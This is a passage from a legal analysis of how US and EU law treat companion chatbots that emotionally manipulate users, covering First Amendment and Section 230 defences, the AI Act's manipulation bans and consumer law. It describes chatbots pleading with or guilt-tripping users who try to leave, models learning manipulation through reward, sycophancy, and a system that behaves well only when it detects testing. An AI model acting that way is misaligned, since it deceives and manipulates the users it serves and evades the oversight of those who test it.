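In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on these arguments in *Garcia*. Character Technologies had argued that the First Amendment barred all of Megan Garcia's claims. Conway accepted part of the argument, holding that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. She compared the company to a beer vendor whom the Supreme Court had allowed to defend the rights of young men who wanted to buy beer. She also noted that the chatbot is not a person and has no constitutional rights.

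The company then had to show that users were receiving speech. Conway said it had relied on comparisons with video games and social media without explaining "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". Courts had protected those media because they communicate ideas or make expressive choices, and she asked how a chatbot's output does the same. She found the output closer to Barrett's example of handing control to an AI tool, and said she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage.

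Conway left the company free to try again with more evidence, so her refusal was not a ruling that the output is unprotected. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement from Garcia's own lawyers, obscured this by listing among the decision's "takeaways" that the outputs "are not protected speech". Conway also did not decide how much protection the output would deserve if it were speech, or whether Garcia's claims could survive that protection, and the case settled before anyone answered those questions.

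FIRE calls Conway's analysis "cursory" and wanted an appeals court to review the issue immediately. The criticism has some merit. Barrett was asking whether a company expresses itself when software removes posts. The software in *Garcia* was writing sentences that a person read and understood, and it is hard to see why that would be less expressive than removing posts. Barrett was also speaking only for herself, about a hypothetical. According to Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment*, a Georgia state court had already suggested that chatbot output could be expressive speech.

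Higher courts will probably conclude that at least some chatbot output is protected speech. If someone asks a chatbot to explain the arguments for abolishing the monarchy, a government ban on the answer would look like censorship whether a person or a machine wrote it. The plaintiffs should therefore prepare arguments that can succeed even if the chatbot's output is speech.

### How different rules would fare

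If the output is speech, a court must next decide how strictly to test a rule that restricts it. Strict scrutiny normally applies to rules that target particular content. The government must prove that the rule serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary, and most of these rules fail. Intermediate scrutiny applies mainly to rules aimed at something other than content, such as limits on noise. The government must show that the rule serves an important interest and doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary. If a rule doesn't restrict protected speech, the government usually needs only a rational reason for it.

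The table gives rough predictions, assuming that courts treat chatbot output as speech.

| Rule | Likely test | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on guilt-tripping adults who try to leave | Strict scrutiny | Probably unconstitutional |
| The same ban, for minors only | Strict scrutiny, but with a stronger government interest | Uncertain |
| Ban on training a model to maximise time in the app | Intermediate scrutiny, if the court considers the rule neutral about content | Reasonable chance of surviving |
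| Notice that the user is talking to an AI | A lenient test for factual disclosures | Probably constitutional |
| Age limit for sexual chatbots | Intermediate scrutiny | Probably constitutional |
| Age limit for all companion chatbots | Probably strict scrutiny | Uncertain |

A ban on manipulative messages is the most vulnerable to a free-speech challenge because an official has to read a message to know whether it breaks the law. Washington's law for minors, for example, would forbid "I'll be lonely without you" but allow "Sleep well". After *Chiles*, a company could call this viewpoint discrimination, since its chatbot may encourage users to leave but may not make them feel guilty about leaving. A law that required the app to end the chat whenever a user says goodbye would be easier to defend. It would stop both pleas to stay and teasers without anyone having to judge whether a message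 is manipulative.

A rule on reward signals has the same advantage, because a regulator could enforce it by inspecting training records. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law banning TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied but used intermediate scrutiny, because the government's aim of protecting users' data was unrelated to the videos' content. Later that year, a federal appeals court refused to block most of California's limits on addictive feeds for children but blocked a rule on displaying "like" counts.

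The best objection to such a rule is that ordinary publishers also try to hold people's attention, and a law forbidding newspapers to choose stories that increase circulation would plainly be unconstitutional. A state would have to explain why a chatbot is different. It could argue that an editor decides what to print, while training for engagement can reward whatever works on a particular user, including tactics nobody at the company would have approved. The state's case would also be helped by evidence that the company had other ways to train an engaging product.

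Disclosure rules are easier to defend. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government may require advertisers to include factual, uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. "You are talking to an AI" is clearly factual, although a company might argue that *Zauderer* covers adverts, not notices that interrupt a story. A warning that companion chatbots damage mental health would be harder to defend. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked Texas from making pornography sites display health warnings, though it upheld the state's age checks.

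The Supreme Court then upheld those age checks in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). It applied intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that states may keep sexual material from children and that checking adults' ages is an ordinary way to do it. The decision should help states keep minors away from sexual chatbots. It doesn't clearly support the GUARD Act's ban on AI companions for minors, because affection and sympathy are not obscene for children, and *Brown* rejected a similar attempt to restrict violent content. In August 2025 the Court let Mississippi enforce age checks for social media while a challenge continued, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.

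### Section 230

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, after a New York court treated an online service as the publisher of its users' posts. The statute forbids treating such a service as the "publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". It defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information.

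Section 230 protects a platform from liability for information provided by "another information content provider". A user writes the lie that appears on Facebook, but when ChatGPT discourages a man from confiding in his family, no other person wrote that sentence, and OpenAI trained the model that composed it. Being responsible "in part" for the content is enough to make OpenAI a content provider. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the members of Congress who wrote the provision, have said they do not think it protects generative AI.

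OpenAI could answer that the model learned from millions of people's writing and that the user's own messages prompted the reply. But human authors also learn from other people's books and answer other people's questions. Under a 2008 appeals court decision about the housing site Roommates.com, a website loses Section 230 protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. If the man wrote only that he might tell his brother, the discouragement came entirely from the model. Section 230 would apply more naturally if a chatbot found a web page and quoted it.

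Section 230 is harder to apply to companion apps in two situations. On Character.AI, users can write and share characters, so the company might claim immunity for a profile in which a user describes a character as a "licensed therapist". It may have a weaker claim for the character's replies, which Garcia alleged depended mostly on the company's programming and training data. The second situation involves a start-up that builds its app on OpenAI's model and argues that OpenAI provided the content. That argument might work if the start-up merely passed on the replies, but not if its system prompt told the model to act like a jealous girlfriend. Even if the start-up were immune, the subscriber could still sue OpenAI.

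The free-speech defence can also weaken the Section 230 defence. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court reasoned that if a platform's recommendations are its own expression under *Moody*, Section 230 does not cover them, because they are not someone else's speech. Critics replied that the statute was meant to protect editorial choices about other people's posts. A chatbot, however, is not choosing among other people's posts. Claiming ChatGPT's replies as its own speech would therefore make it harder for OpenAI to attribute them to someone else.

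Press reports that courts have rejected the Section 230 defence for chatbots seem to confuse it with other defences. They usually cite *Garcia*, but in her order Conway identifies the defendants' main arguments as the First Amendment and the claim that Character.AI is not a product. Five months after her ruling, Bloomberg Government reported that no company had yet invoked Section 230 in the chatbot cases. OpenAI has since raised it in *Raine*, but no ruling appears to be public.

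Social media companies have a much better claim to the Section 230 defence than chatbot companies do. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports that Meta is using it to challenge the Los Angeles addiction verdict, arguing that the plaintiff, K.G.M., was addicted to other people's content. By contrast, Techdirt's *liability* page reports that a Munich court treated Google's AI-written search summaries as the company's own content under German law.

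In August 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states also made Section 230 less useful to companies that do qualify. It held that the statute protects companies from liability but gives them no right to avoid being sued. Mike Masnick criticises the ruling on Techdirt's *section 230* page, arguing that the statute was valuable mainly because it ended bad cases before they became expensive. The ruling came in a social media case, but it binds the federal court hearing *Lyons v. OpenAI*. If that court rejected a Section 230 defence from OpenAI, the company would probably have to go through the exchange of evidence, and perhaps a trial, before it could appeal.

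### The Florida State University shooting

A federal court in Florida could soon test both defences. A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025, and Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of them, sued OpenAI in May 2026. She alleges that Phoenix Ikner, the student accused of the shooting, used ChatGPT to plan the attack and asked it when the student union was busiest. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* reports her argument that OpenAI should have designed ChatGPT so that someone would be alerted that police might need to investigate. Ikner has pleaded not guilty.

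OpenAI, which denies that it had any duty to warn, asked the court in September to dismiss the case. In October Joshi replied that the company could not use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Her lawyers also argue that Section 230 gives OpenAI no immunity, according to Law Commentary's *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT*. No decision appears to be public.

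The free-speech defence looks stronger here than in the suicide cases. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) argues that ChatGPT gave neutral information in response to questions that did not obviously reveal a plan to kill. Anyone may publish facts such as the busiest hours at a student union. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, but the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help murderers, and OpenAI has made no such concession.

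A win for OpenAI in Joshi's suit would therefore not necessarily defeat a claim about emotional manipulation. Joshi mainly objects to information that ChatGPT gave and to the lack of an alert. The plaintiff in the long-conversation case complains that the chatbot encouraged a man to rely on it and turned him against getting help. A ruling that the Constitution fully protects every chatbot reply would hurt both plaintiffs, but the judge could dismiss Joshi's suit on narrower grounds, such as that OpenAI had no duty to warn.

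### Starbuck v. Google

On 24 July 2026 Delaware judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss a defamation suit over a chatbot's words, without first deciding whether those words are speech. The plaintiff, conservative activist Robby Starbuck, says that Google's Bard chatbot falsely accused him of sexual assault, linked him to a white supremacist and offered arguments for executing him. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Adams called such cases "a new frontier for defamation law" but decided the motion on ordinary defamation precedents. The article mentions no ruling on Section 230.

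Courts have long allowed damages for false statements that harm a person's reputation, but the First Amendment limits these defamation suits by requiring proof of fault. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. That is difficult when a company's chatbot, rather than an employee, wrote the statement. Plaintiffs in manipulation cases would have the same difficulty if courts required proof that a company knew its chatbot was manipulating someone.

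Starbuck answers that Google deliberately built bias against him into the model, and he says he learned this from the chatbot. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses this theory, which Adams called "sensational". But she would not rule out, before seeing any evidence, that the chatbot could examine its own programming.

She was right to wait for evidence, but a chatbot's own admission is a poor substitute for it. A language model can produce a convincing account of its design without having access to the facts, and a sycophantic model is likely to agree with whatever the user already suspects. People who feel manipulated by a companion chatbot may well ask it whether its makers trained it to keep them talking. If it says yes, their lawyers should cite the answer when they request the training records, but rely on the records at trial.

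## The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative systems

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects free expression but allows proportionate limits on it. Article 5 of the AI Act, a regulation that the EU adopted in 2024, bans some manipulative AI systems for users of every age. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits harmful manipulation and deception, and Article 5(1)(b) prohibits exploiting people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or social or economic situation. Both prohibitions are narrower than they sound, mainly because they require significant harm.

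The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices*, published in February 2025, give the most detailed interpretation of the ban. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on how to interpret the ban, according to *Prohibited practices*, an overview by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

### What Article 5(1)(a) prohibits

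An AI system falls under the first ban only if:

- it uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques
- these have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour
- they do so by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise would not have
- and this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

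A plausible causal link must also connect the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm.

The ban covers the provider, which puts the system on the market under its own name, and anyone who uses the system professionally. A start-up that sells a companion built on OpenAI's model is therefore a provider itself. The Commission also expects makers of general-purpose chatbots to build in safeguards against manipulation they can reasonably foresee. The ban exempts laboratory experiments with manipulative techniques, but not real-world testing, such as trying different pleas on paying subscribers.

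Subliminal techniques, such as images shown too briefly to notice, work outside a person's awareness. The Commission's first draft of the Act covered only these, and the European Parliament pushed to add purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Without that change, the ban would hardly apply to chatbots, because users can read their pleas and flattery on the screen.

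Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of influencing behaviour. The teaser "I want to say one more thing" could qualify if the chatbot has nothing to add. An ordinary hallucination generally doesn't qualify if the company has warned users and added safeguards, and the system isn't meant for a sensitive area such as health. The Commission also gives the example of a system that detects when it is being tested and behaves well only during the test.

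The Act doesn't define "purposefully manipulative". The Commission takes it to mean techniques that are designed to, or "objectively aim" to, influence behaviour in a way that undermines free choice. The Act's preamble includes influence that people are aware of but cannot resist, so a company can't escape the ban just because a chatbot's guilt trip was obvious.

### When the system learned it in training

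The Commission interprets the word "purposefully" broadly, applying the ban even to systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". It says a model may learn to manipulate from its training data, for which it cites Carroll and colleagues, or through reinforcement learning, if manipulation earns a higher reward.

The objective can also belong to the system, because the Act's definition of an AI system includes implicit objectives, which need not be written down. If a company trained its companion chatbot to increase the time users spend in the app, a regulator could argue that keeping users from leaving had become one of the system's objectives, even if the engineers didn't intend it.

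A court might not accept this reading. The Commission itself says that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines, and a company would argue that "purposefully" must exclude something. The Commission says the word excludes "merely incidental" manipulation, as long as the provider took appropriate precautions wherever significant harm was reasonably likely. In practice, a regulator would then judge the provider's care rather than its purpose. In the case of GPT-4o's sycophancy, the regulator would ask why OpenAI had not tested for it before launch.

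### How much distortion and how much harm

To be material, a distortion of behaviour has to be substantial. The Commission takes its method for assessing this from EU consumer law. An authority considers how the average member of the targeted group would react and doesn't have to prove that anyone's behaviour changed. If manipulation is highly personalised, the authority may consider a particular individual instead. Considering individuals would help against a model that had learned to send pleading messages only to the 2% of users who can't resist them, because the average user would never see those messages.

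The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. To decide whether it is significant, the Commission looks at how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are.

Small harms to one person can add up, since psychological damage may build slowly and even short-lived effects can matter if they happen often. Adding up small harms across people is much harder because, although the number of victims is relevant, the effects on individuals must still be "material and significant in each case". A regulator therefore couldn't simply add up the seconds lost to a million pleas, as the FTC might under its unfairness test.

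The ban also excludes harm from causes outside the system that the provider could not reasonably foresee or control. The Commission's example is a user who becomes depressed because of events in his personal life that the provider doesn't know about. This example doesn't suit chatbots well, because people tell them about such events. If a user has told a chatbot that he sees no way out, the provider will find it hard to argue that it could not have known his state of mind.

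### The Commission's chatbot examples

The guidelines contain many examples, and the table shows those closest to emotional manipulation.

| Chatbot | How the Commission treats it |
|---|---|
| A wellbeing chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities and steers them into dangerous exercise | Prohibited if serious injury is foreseeable, even if the provider never intended it |
| A chatbot that promotes self-harm or suicide | An example of significant physical harm |
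| A companion app that uses emotional cues to make users dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour | An example of psychological harm, with suicidal behaviour as a possible result |
| A human-like system that fosters unhealthy attachment in children and manipulates how long they stay | An example of exploiting age |
| A therapeutic chatbot that gets people with mental disabilities to buy expensive medical products | An example of exploiting disability |
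| A companion designed to be human-like and engaging, but unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency | Outside the ban |
| A therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help users stop smoking | Outside the ban, because the discomfort is temporary and the benefits outweigh it |

The two companion apps for adults have much the same design. Both imitate a person and use emotion to hold users' attention. They differ mostly in what happens to their users, which a company may not know until it has thousands of them. A developer that wants to comply with the ban has to study its users for signs of dependency, because it can't tell from its code or system prompt whether the ban covers its app.

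Lawful persuasion may appeal to feelings as well as reason. According to the Commission, it is open about the system's aims, gives accurate information and lets people weigh it for themselves. It usually benefits both sides, whereas manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. By this standard, a chatbot that reminds a user she wanted to finish her cover letter is using persuasion.

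Consent can also make a difference. An app that teaches a language through subliminal techniques isn't manipulative if the learner knows about them and freely agrees. A company that sells AI companions might similarly argue that its subscriber chose a clingy character and read a notice about how it works. This is a fair argument for the character's affection, but that choice at sign-up is weak evidence that, months later, she wants the character to keep her from going to bed.

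The Commission contrasts a business that openly analyses customers' emotions to help them with one that manipulates them by secretly detecting when they will accept a higher price. Advocacy groups accuse Replika of offering lonely users paid upgrades at emotionally charged moments, and doing so would be fairly close to the manipulation the Commission describes.

### Vulnerable groups

Article 5(1)(b) has no list of techniques, and a regulator doesn't have to show that anyone's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. The system must instead:

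- exploit a vulnerability that is due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation
- have the objective or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour of a person in that group
- and cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

Age covers children under 18 as well as older people. Disability includes long-term mental and intellectual impairments. A specific social or economic situation could be extreme poverty, membership of an ethnic minority or, in some cases, temporary unemployment. The Commission excludes loneliness, the vulnerability that companion apps are most likely to exploit, because anyone can experience it. It adds that exploiting loneliness may still fall under Article 5(1)(a).

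The second ban is therefore most useful for children. The Commission says that children form attachments to AI systems more easily than adults do, and that a risk acceptable for adults may be unacceptable for children. The 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights group, welcomed this in *AI systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of children are now illegal*. But even when the user is a child, the regulator has to show that significant harm is likely. Washington's law, by contrast, bans chatbots from simulating distress when a minor says goodbye, without requiring proof of harm.

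### The two example cases

In the goodbye case, the technique is probably manipulative enough. The companion pleads in a third of its farewells, so the pleas are hardly incidental, and the woman's awareness of them is no defence. It is doubtful that they substantially distort her behaviour, since the pleas in the farewell experiments kept users for less than half a minute longer on average. The case is most likely to fail on harm. Even if she lost 26 seconds every night for a year, the total would be about two hours and forty minutes. A regulator would need evidence that the pleas regularly made users lose sleep or become dependent.

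Article 5(1)(b) would help her even less, because she is an adult and loneliness is not a vulnerability it covers. If she were 14, she would belong to a protected group, but the regulator would still have to prove the harm.

The long-conversation case easily meets the harm requirement, since serious self-harm is one of the Commission's own examples. The man might also not otherwise have decided to hide his despair from his family. Causation is easier to establish than in an American injury suit. The regulator needs a plausible link and can show that the system is reasonably likely to harm users like him, without proving that a safer chatbot would have saved him.

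The technique is the weakest element of the regulator's case, because most of the replies look like sympathy. The company will say that any manipulation was incidental and point to its crisis messages. The regulator's best response would be evidence that the company knew its safeguards weakened in long conversations and did too little about it. A few terrible months are not a disability, so the case under Article 5(1)(b) would probably fail on vulnerability unless the man had a long-term condition such as chronic depression.

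### Whether the ban is too narrow

DIGILAW Clinique, a law clinic at the French university Sciences Po, and BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI. They found that Replika had strong guardrails but still fostered dependency. They argue that the Act's requirement of significant harm often excludes psychological harm, and they want the law to recognise dependency and emotional manipulation as damage even without physical injury.

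Taken literally, the first claim is wrong, because the Commission lists psychological harm and illustrates it with a companion app. But the harms in that example are suicidal behaviour and danger to others, which follow from dependency, and it is unclear whether dependency alone would be enough for the ban to apply. The Commission also concedes that psychological harm is difficult to measure, so a cautious authority may wait until someone has been seriously harmed before it acts.

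*Unveiling Hidden Assumptions* (Boine, 2025), a doctoral thesis on EU AI law, argues that legislators relied on flawed assumptions about rationality and free will, and so left a wide range of manipulation outside the Act's ban.

The Commission's definition of "informed decision" illustrates her point. It describes a decision made with knowledge of the options, their risks and benefits, and the system's possible effects on one's behaviour. The woman in the goodbye case may know all of this and still feel unable to leave politely. The preamble partly answers the objection by referring to influence that people cannot resist, but most people can resist a plea from an app, even if they find it unpleasant to refuse.

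There is still a good case for keeping the ban narrow. It can take a product off the market and cost its maker 7% of worldwide turnover, which is a very heavy penalty for a single clingy message. If any emotional appeal could trigger the ban, cautious companies would strip the warmth from products that make some people less lonely. Milder manipulation can also still be illegal under EU consumer law, which has no threshold of significant harm. However, a narrow ban should be predictable, and this one depends on several judgements that no court has yet explained. The Future of Privacy Forum calls the Act's threshold high and some of its elements highly subjective.

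### Enforcement so far

The two bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and fines since 2 August 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. Each member state chooses its own enforcement authorities. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may complain to these authorities, and if a case crosses borders, the Commission can decide whether the practice is prohibited. The Future of Privacy Forum calls this system highly fragmented.

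No case under either provision appears to be public as of December 2026. Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's maker €5 million in 2025, but under privacy law, for weak age checks and for using people's data without a legal basis. These violations are much easier to prove than manipulation, which may be why a regulator would start with them.

### What the transparency duty adds

Article 50 requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. It has applied since 2 August 2026. A breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, and the regulator doesn't have to prove harm. Providers must also mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form. Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green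 light* (2026).

Like the American disclosure laws, Article 50 would change little in either example case. The Commission accepts that a chatbot may still distort people's behaviour after a disclosure notice.

Article 50 also requires businesses that use emotion recognition to inform the people exposed to it. But the Act, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines emotion recognition as inferring feelings from biometric data. A companion chatbot that infers sadness from a user's voice may therefore be covered, while one that infers it from a text message saying "I'm so lonely" isn't. The duty also doesn't cover a chatbot that only simulates feelings. Teo and colleagues similarly argue that the wider debate concentrates too much on machines that recognise emotions rather than those that imitate them.

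### The 2026 amendments

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed many rules for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028 but left the two manipulation bans unchanged. It also added bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and on intimate images of people who have not consented. Both have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the Council, which represents the member states, and the Parliament both wanted such a ban, although the Commission had not proposed one. Legislators were therefore willing to extend Article 5 to address a specific abuse, but they did not name companion chatbots.

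Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendments expand the enforcement role of the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. This may be the change most relevant to manipulation, because a central office with technical staff is better placed to examine reward signals than 27 sets of national authorities. The original Act already let the office supervise systems whose provider also made the underlying model, such as ChatGPT. Small companion apps built on another company's model may still be left to national authorities.

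China has written rules specifically for AI companions. The draft released in December 2025 targeted addiction and psychological harm, and expressly prohibited emotional manipulation that damages users' mental health (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Five agencies issued the final measures on 10 April 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, and they took effect on 15 July. They cover services that simulate a human personality and provide continuing emotional interaction, with exemptions for work assistants, education and research. Providers must detect emotional distress, intervene in a crisis and curb addictive use, according to IAPP's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. Dao Insights' *Chatbot breakup* adds that platforms must not encourage emotional dependency or excessive use. Such a rule could cover the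 goodbye plea without proof of significant harm. It also gives officials wide discretion, and the measures' stated aims include national security as well as users' rights, as Chen (2026) reports in *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*.

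## European consumer law and the new Product Liability Directive

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 might apply to the plea in the goodbye case even without proof of significant harm. It governs how businesses treat consumers before, during and after a sale, so it covers what a companion app tells an existing subscriber. It offers less to a man who has seriously harmed himself, because it deals with consumers' economic decisions. He would do better under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026.

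### Misleading and aggressive practices

Under the 2005 directive, a practice is misleading if it gives false information or omits important information in a way that is likely to lead the average consumer to make a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have made. The American test for deception is similar, and under both tests the teaser "I want to say one more thing" is easier to challenge than "I'll be hurt".

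The ban on aggressive practices suits emotional manipulation better. A practice is aggressive if:

- it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence
- this significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice, or is likely to
- and it leads them, or is likely to lead them, to a transactional decision they would not otherwise have made.

Undue influence means exploiting a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure, even without threats or lies, in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision.

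The directive also has a blacklist of practices that are always illegal. One is telling a consumer that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if she doesn't buy. In *Orange Polska* (2019), a case about couriers who waited while customers signed phone contracts, the EU's Court of Justice said a courier might be acting aggressively if he told a customer that he could get a bad appraisal from his employer unless she signed. A companion chatbot has no employer, but its plea uses guilt in much the same way.

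The company can't avoid liability by showing that nobody wrote the chatbot's plea. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a cable company mistakenly gave one customer a wrong date, and the Court held that even a single unintentional error could be a misleading practice.

### The average consumer after Compass Banca

The Court assumes that the average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. That sounds like someone who would simply close the app.

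*Compass Banca* (2024) made this assumption less of an obstacle. An Italian lender had offered customers insurance unrelated to their loans when they were borrowing, and Italy's competition authority thought this could make them believe the loan depended on the insurance. The Court held that cognitive biases can impair even an average consumer's decisions, but it refused to treat the joint offer as aggressive in itself. An authority must still show that the practice is likely to distort the behaviour of a reasonably careful person.

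The farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues come close to showing this, since ordinary adults stayed longer on average after every manipulative reply. But a few people who stay for a long time can raise an average, and according to the directive's preamble, the average consumer test is not a statistical test.

If a practice is likely to affect only an identifiable group that is vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, an authority judges it by the average member of that group, provided the trader could have foreseen the effect. Loneliness is not on this list, but the European Commission treats the list as open-ended in its 2021 guidance. A company that advertises its companions to lonely people could hardly claim that it had not foreseen lonely people using them.

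### Whether staying is a transactional decision

The woman in the goodbye case buys nothing that evening, which raises the question of whether she makes a "transactional decision". The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive defines this as a decision about whether and how to buy, pay for, keep or dispose of a product, or exercise a contractual right. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), the Court included closely related decisions, such as entering a shop. The Commission's guidance, which doesn't bind courts, also includes continuing to use a service, for example by scrolling through a feed.

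The broad reading is easiest to defend for a free app that carries adverts, because users give their attention in exchange for the service. The woman pays a flat monthly fee, so an extra half-minute of chat earns the company nothing directly and uses some computing power. A regulator would have to argue that staying tonight makes her more likely to renew, or that using a paid service is always an economic decision.

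The company would also deny that it has a position of power over the user, because she can leave whenever she likes and her contract doesn't oblige her to chat. The regulator's best answer is that the company knows from her conversations what makes her feel guilty, while she knows nothing comparable about the company. No court appears to have decided whether a user's emotional dependence on a chatbot puts its maker in a position of power.

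An authority would therefore have a fair chance against a company whose chatbot routinely pleads, and a much better one if it does so when a customer tries to cancel. Cancelling is clearly a transactional decision, and the directive lists disproportionate barriers to ending a contract among the signs of an aggressive practice. Consumers can claim compensation, a price reduction or an end to the contract, though compensation for 26 lost seconds would be small.

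Sciences Po's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC argue that the directive is weak in digital settings because its underlying model is outdated. After *Compass Banca*, their criticism of the legal test seems too harsh, but the enforcement record supports them. No authority appears to have used the directive against an emotionally manipulative chatbot. In the nearest case, Italy's competition authority investigated the Chinese company DeepSeek over its chatbot's hallucinations and accepted a promise of clearer warnings.

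### The fine on Replika's maker

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the maker of Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. It fined the company €5 million in 2025.

The authority imposed the fine for the missing legal basis, the weak age checks and an inadequate privacy policy, not for manipulation. No appeal appears to be public. The authority opened a separate inquiry into how the company trained its model, which could eventually reveal more about Replika's behaviour than the fine did.

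Data protection law could still limit manipulation indirectly, because a companion chatbot needs stored intimate details about a user to select a plea that will work. DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC doubt that vulnerable users can meaningfully consent to companies using such details. A regulator who agreed could stop a company from using them without deciding whether any message was manipulative.

### The gap in the Digital Services Act

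Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, an EU regulation on online intermediaries, seems aimed at dark patterns. It forbids online platforms from designing their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise seriously impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions.

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act covers few companion chatbots because it applies only to online platforms. An online platform is a service that stores users' content and spreads it to the public, and a private chat with a companion does neither. Character.AI may qualify to the extent that it publishes characters that users create, but conversations with those characters are harder to fit within the definition. Article 25 also excludes any practice already covered by the 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or data protection law.

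### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a regulation that would close this gap. It would replace the 2005 directive and apply directly in every member state. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would forbid traders from running an online interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for widespread infringements. Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions on the proposal. The rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force.

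Two smaller changes would help in the goodbye case. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposal expressly treats continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. The proposal would also recognise vulnerability caused by personal circumstances, if these are grave enough to impair a consumer's judgement. A recent bereavement might qualify, but ordinary loneliness probably would not.

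A company might argue that what a chatbot says is not part of its "interface", but the blacklist in the act's annex could make that argument irrelevant, depending on its final wording. Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* lists ten entries from a draft that leaked two days before publication, including constant pressure on consumers to change a choice they have already made. A companion chatbot that pleads with users to stay each time they say goodbye does something very similar. 东方财富网's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, says the leaked draft also had provisions on chatbots that simulate personal relationships to prolong interaction.

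For adults, however, the Commission would mostly rely on letting users turn off features that encourage excessive or compulsive use, such as endless scrolling and daily streaks. According to Stroebele Romero (2026) in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen's reason is that many adults like these features, such as streaks in language-learning apps. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, fears another "stupid cookie banner", and the Social Democrat Katarina Barley wants such features off by default. Barley's approach would work better for companion chatbots, because the users most attached to a clingy character are the least likely to look for a way to turn that behavior off.

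Consumer and digital-rights groups wanted more. DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC had called for a ban on addictive features, exploitative personalisation and chatbots that pose as licensed professionals. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) welcomes the new prohibitions on behalf of the campaign network EDRi but objects that they still leave too much of the work to users. She cites the Commission's estimate that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer harm a year, including the value of lost time, which is hard to establish as a legal injury in the United States.

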